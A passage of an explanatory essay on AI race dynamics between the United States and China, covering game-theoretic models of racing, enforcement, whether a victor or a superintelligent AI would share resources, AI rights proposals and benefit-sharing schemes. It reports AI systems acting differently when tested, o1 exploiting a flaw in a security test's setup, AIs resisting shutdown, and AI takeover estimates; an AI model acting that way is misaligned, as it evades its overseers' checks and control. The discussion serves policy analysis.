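A would still need to verify that B's system worked as B described, which Moorhouse recognizes could be hard. Testing might not be enough, because leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Rendall and colleagues, who note this problem, also warn that adversaries can manipulate such systems, so a third party might trick one into punishing a violation that never happened.

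The two powers could instead build a joint military force, controlled by AI systems tasked only with enforcing the deal and keeping order. In the past, any force strong enough to police the great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Moorhouse thinks the danger of capture might matter less with AI, because both sides would design the system's motives together and could check them. This depends heavily on methods for checking an AI's motives, and a mistake would leave both powers facing an armed system that neither controlled.

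Less drastically, the rivals could merge some of their functions until each depends too much on the other to fight. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. But this took decades, and most members were already allies.

Moorhouse is unsure whether any of these methods would be good enough, but he is more hopeful than not. States could combine them, and an attractive enough deal may be worth signing even if it might collapse. He also recognizes that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange to trust. The need to agree early makes this worse, because nobody will have had much chance to test them.

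### Is a race a prisoner's dilemma?

Enforcement has to be very strong if each side always has a reason to cheat. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated than that both did. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

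Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum model two states that each decide whether to race to build artificial general intelligence. They begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then change them to reflect their own arguments. The table shows what a state gets in each outcome.

| Payoffs after each change | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back while its rival races |
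|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a trust dilemma. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters in this model, so a larger shared gain helps if it makes mutual restraint better than racing alone, but any further increase has no effect.

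In the two-actor example, if victory were certain, racing against a rival that held back would remain the best outcome at any level of growth. But the chance of failure at which mutual restraint becomes better falls from 59% with 50% growth to about 8% with thousandfold growth. Abundance doesn't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma by itself, but it means that a much smaller risk of failure is enough to do so.

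Even in a trust dilemma, a state that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that certainty that a rival will race is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to follow. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain. They also argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a race. In October 2026, writing with Matthew Rendall, they still thought it far from clear that a race had begun, partly because the United States had repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips.

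Katzke and Futerman use a similar model with two states, but their payoffs also show how much trust is needed. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Mutual restraint is worth so much more because they expect a race to risk war, loss of control over AI, and the end of democracy in a country that won. If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, a state should hold back too when

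10 × q > 2 × q + 1 × (1 − q)

This is true when *q* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50% confident, and if it were worth 100, about 1% would be enough. A larger shared gain therefore makes cooperation possible with much weaker monitoring, but only if it is larger relative to the other outcomes. Multiplying all four payoffs by ten would leave the threshold at 11%, while raising the value of racing alone from 2 to 9 would increase it to 50%.

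Another of their examples shows that a little distrust can be enough to start a race. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence project has a 10% chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. If the United States cared only about its own survival, it would go ahead.

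### Can two rivals slow down together?

In these models, each side chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead study two companies that can speed up or slow down at any moment, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses a speed from 0, a complete pause, to 1, an all-out race. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between the two. Whenever the leading company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

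A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall, less steeply, with its rival's. Let *a* be the rate at which its own progress raises its profits, *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *v* the speed of safety research. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of a − b. If both keep pace with safety, the rate is only v × (a − b), but there is no risk of disaster. The outcome depends on *d*, a measure of the risk that racing creates:

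- If d is below (1 − v) × (a − b), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not.
- If d is between that limit and (1 − v) × a, both racing and restraint are stable.
- If d is above (1 − v) × a, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

The first limit is the growth each company gives up when both slow down. The second is higher because a company that slows down alone also lets its rival catch up.

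In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a is 2, b is 1 and v is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both companies would be better off if they both slowed down. But if the leader slows down and its rival keeps racing, the leader loses its lead and gets only a brief period of safety. It therefore prefers to race unless it expects its rival to slow down too.

In this model, making both companies' profits a thousand times larger throughout would change nothing, because a disaster would cost more but racing would also pay more. Restraint would become harder, however, if progress made their joint profits grow faster. For example, raising a from 2 to 3 moves the first limit from 0.5 to 1, so a risk that stayed at 0.9 however far ahead of safety the companies got would no longer be high enough to sustain restraint.

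Drexler's argument suggests the opposite, and two differences explain why. These companies maximize average profit, so each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. Their growth also comes directly from developing AI, so any slowdown in development delays that growth. Abundance is more likely to encourage restraint among governments that value each additional gain less than the last and don't mind waiting a few years.

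Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival responds. If the risk stays at 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, as in the same example, restraint can last as long as the delay in detection is no more than 0.61 of the time a racing company takes to advance by one unit of capability. If the risk is 0.6, the limit drops to 0.09. Rivals that consider a race only moderately dangerous therefore need to detect cheating much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators track their internal progress, which would serve the same purpose as Drexler's structured transparency.

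Some cooperation may not need much detection or enforcement. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so a state that learns how to control it has a reason to share the method even with an enemy. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A government might still hesitate to share its method, because AI is a more useful weapon for a rival that can control it reliably.

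## Would the winner share, and what sharing arrangements have been proposed?

If no agreement holds and one side wins everything, the losers may still hope that the winner shares. If total wealth grew a thousandfold, the winner could leave its rival as rich as it is today by giving it 0.05% of the total. Losing would be much less frightening if the losers could count on that.

How much the winner shares depends on how much it cares about the loser. Suppose A has all 1,000 units and logarithmic utility, and cares about B's utility 1% as much as its own. A then does best by giving B about 9.9 units, nearly twenty times what B has today. If A cared only 0.05% as much, it would give B about half a unit, which is what B has now. If A didn't care at all, it would give B nothing, however rich A became.

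Growth helps less if the winner has linear values. Suppose the winner, A, values each of its own units equally and weighs them against the logarithm of B's holding. A's preferred gift to B is then the same number of units whether A has 10 or 1,000.

### The billionaire and the sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disputes the argument that superintelligent AI would leave humans alone because the solar system is so large that Earth would hardly matter to it. His reply appeared in MIRI's 2024 *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 0.000000045% of its energy to leave a gap that kept Earth lit. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault does not give that amount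 to everyone who wants it, even though it is a tiny share of his wealth.

Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with Arnault sometimes doing good. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but so could someone with far less money, so his wealth explains very little about whether he buys it. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

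An AI with modest goals might take a little energy and stop. Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would be satisfied with such an AI. If one escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that training AI systems on harder and harder problems makes them more tenacious. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a security test, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test's setup, started a new copy of the program and had it print the answer.

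That example shows persistence at an assigned task, which is much weaker than wanting all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when there are many AI systems, because only one of them has to want more. He also warns against assuming that people have no large ambitions just because they have never pursued any, since nobody has offered them the universe. This fits the earlier point that, when values are mixed, a faint wish for something without limit may appear only after other wants are met.

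### How little concern would be enough?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that the winner needs some motive to spare the losers, but thinks a very weak one could be enough. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He thinks humanity devotes more than a millionth of its resources to protecting weaker creatures. He would therefore be surprised if we could be confident that an AI would care a million times less than people do.

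Soares answers in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. He also thinks there are many ways to care about a weaker party without giving it what it wants. If people met a young alien civilization, they might rather teach it about friendship than grant its wishes. An AI could likewise use the few resources it set aside for humans to change them into something it liked better.

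*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the research organization Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. It gives about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to do this. The motive could be its own concern for people, or the prospect of a reward from aliens or other powerful beings who care about them.

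Even so, Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die if AI systems seize power, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. Killing people might make the takeover easier, and a very weak motive to spare them wouldn't prevent that. The motive might also fail later, because an impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay, several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down, or an AI might never get around to such a low priority. Even if the motive did keep people alive, they could end up in a shelter on a planet whose oceans had boiled.

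These figures are guesses, and a reader replying to the essay puts the chance that an AI would care at all at no more than 10–15%. But both sides of this debate accept that sparing people would take very few resources. A slight motive might therefore be enough, though the winner might not have one, or might not act on it when the losers got in the way.

A victorious government would be more likely to share than an unfamiliar AI, because it would be made up of people, most of whom care about others at least a little. But it might also withhold help to stay far ahead, punish an old enemy or stop the loser from rearming. And a loser with no leverage could not stop the winner's next leader from taking back what had been given. A small guaranteed share is therefore worth much more to a potential loser than the same amount expected as charity.

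### When one of the rivals is an AI system

If an AI is one of the rivals, humans could try, before it can win, to give it a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The proposal covers systems that can plan strategically and have goals people don't share, but that would run a real risk in an all-out conflict.

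Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer has good reason to shut it down, so the AI has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI would add little deterrence, because it already expects to lose everything.

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and an AI as a prisoner's dilemma. If they leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. The table shows how different rights change the peaceful outcome.

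| The AI's rights | Peaceful outcome | Payoff to the AI | Payoff to humans | Is it stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | They leave each other alone | 3,000 | 3,000 | No |
| Protection from deletion | Humans exploit the AI, and it obeys | 1,500 | 3,500 | Yes, but only with some payoffs |
| Property and contracts | They keep trading | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 | Yes, if each expects the other to trade |

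Protection from deletion works in the second row because the AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, exploiting an obedient AI would leave less than 4,000 to divide, too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans might also withdraw the protection whenever keeping it meant giving up a lot, so the AI would have little reason to trust the protection.

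Contracts would let humans and AIs trade to the benefit of both. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but not a promise by either side never to destroy the other, because whichever side destroyed the other would control the courts.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken by attacking at the start. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If the value of each trade falls by more than 0.06% from the one before, the total never reaches 5,000. With one trade a day, the discount can be at most about 20% a year. With one trade a year, both sides would have to value a gain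 a century away at no less than 94% of the same gain today.

As in the models of racing states, multiplying every payoff by a thousand would not change the rivals' choices. Growth makes peace more attractive only if it increases the gains from trade by more than it increases what an attacker could seize.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less willing to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But these were people whose work or property was useful to each other, and a very capable AI might not need anything from humans.

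### Would an AI still need people?

Salib and Goldstein think an AI might still pay people to work, even if it could do every job better. They imagine a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost legal fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers, so that it could use all its computing power to look for primes.

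This depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it can gain by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong reason to take the power supply and let people starve.

MIRI makes a similar objection. Comparative advantage explains why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries go on existing. Cars did not make it profitable to keep every horse alive, and European settlers could often gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. For trade to protect people, an AI would have to value what they produced with their sunlight more than what it could produce with the same sunlight.

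The growth that makes sharing less of a sacrifice could therefore make human labour less useful. Factories that build robots and chips without human help would ease the shortage of machines that gave people work, leaving energy and land as the main limits. So trade would protect people best early in the expansion. During that period, an AI might also expect its power to grow and wait for a safer moment to attack.

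Salib and Goldstein would try to prevent this by denying AIs the rights to privacy, self-improvement and unlimited copying. An AI could also lose its legal protection if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. Enforcing these limits would require close monitoring, as an agreement between states would. Granting rights would not restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses and had no use for people. But they argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, because people facing defeat could destroy the resources it wanted.

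Some AI systems might take far fewer resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score. Its developers could provide the score using almost no resources, without changing the deployed model. That could satisfy an AI with satiable values, but the AI that wants prime numbers will always want more.

### Promises to share the gains

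Under several proposals, rivals would commit, before any of them has won, to sharing the winner's gains. The Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. For example, a company might promise a fifth of its profits above 1% of world output, which is a little over $1 trillion a year. If it earned twice that amount, it would owe more than $200 billion. Making the promise costs a company little, because it would owe nothing if it never earned such profits.

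Courts would enforce the clause as a contract, but no leading AI company had publicly signed one by the end of 2025. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025 and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead. The non-profit can still benefit enormously if the company succeeds, but OpenAI replaced the original promise before it had paid out.

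A windfall clause would also do little to reassure a rival government, because it binds only the company that signs it. China would still worry about what the American government might do with the company's technology.

Governments could share AI's benefits more directly. In 2025, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out three broad options: sharing computing power and other inputs, access to AI systems, or the money that AI earns. Poorer countries would be the main recipients. Sharing money would give them resources without a new military capability, but would leave them dependent on later payments. Computing power would be harder for the donor to take back and easier for the recipient to misuse.

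No international body can force a country to share in any of these ways. In July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding, Chinese-sponsored resolution that encouraged countries to help poorer ones develop and use AI, but it gave nobody a claim on future profits.

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose an American-led AGI project modeled on Intelsat, in which a treaty would give members a share of the benefits as well as votes. The plan offers most to countries the United States would accept as partners. If China stayed outside, it would face a stronger coalition and have no share of what the coalition produced.

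The members would also have to trust the country hosting the computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. This would give several countries something the leader needed, which they could withhold to defend their share, at least until the leader learned to replace it.

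Enforcement would be much harsher under *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as one of two proposals in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Such a threat could stop one side from abandoning cooperation to take everything, but it would be less useful for making a winner share, because by then the winner might be able to protect its data centres. As of late 2026, neither government had adopted the plan.

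### Drafting agreements that nobody wants yet

Governments are unlikely to sign any of these schemes while they regard the wealth involved as science fiction. Drexler offered a political strategy for this problem in his London talk. He argued that the technologies decision-makers find credible did not overlap at all with those that physics and engineering make realistic.

His solution is to begin with less extreme technologies that raise the same questions. Officials who won't discuss factories at the limits of physics may discuss automation that puts many people out of work. They may consider cheap solar power, which could also power the removal of carbon dioxide from the air, before they consider using a large part of the Sun's output. A policy that works for the milder case may also work for the extreme one.

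The discussions would be track two diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks among people such as academics and retired officials. Participants would look for policies that many groups could accept, and draft agreements to put them into effect. Governments that doubted the underlying forecast could still treat the drafts as contingency plans, in case AI turned out to matter as much as some people said.

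Drexler expects reality eventually to give "a hard shove" that discredits existing policies. Leaders would then look for alternatives and find some already worked out. It would also help if each government knew the others had seen the same plans, because none would have to wonder whether it was alone in considering them.

The case for preparing is stronger if events move quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit on the real decision would have led the United States to take far greater risks. In 20 minutes, nobody could work out how to divide the world's future wealth,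 but leaders might be able to approve a draft they already understood.

However, the event that convinces governments may also reveal who is winning, which would end the uncertainty that made sharing attractive. Governments could avoid this by signing early, but they would have to commit to a future they still doubted, which is more than Drexler asks of them.

### Where the two governments stood in late 2026

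American policy in late 2026 was still to win the AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and the president's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The administration's AI plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, proposed spreading American AI to other countries, but mainly through exports to allies.

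Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Its diplomacy also gave more attention to sharing. In July 2025, a year after the UN resolution, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI. Such proposals can win China goodwill among poorer countries and require little of it, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead.

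The people building advanced AI had begun to move away from the American government's position. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow development. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

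Drexler hoped for this kind of change in acceptable opinion, and it could make unofficial talks easier. But the leaders of the AI companies were calling for a slower expansion, which would not settle how to divide its results. Neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly offered the other a guaranteed share.
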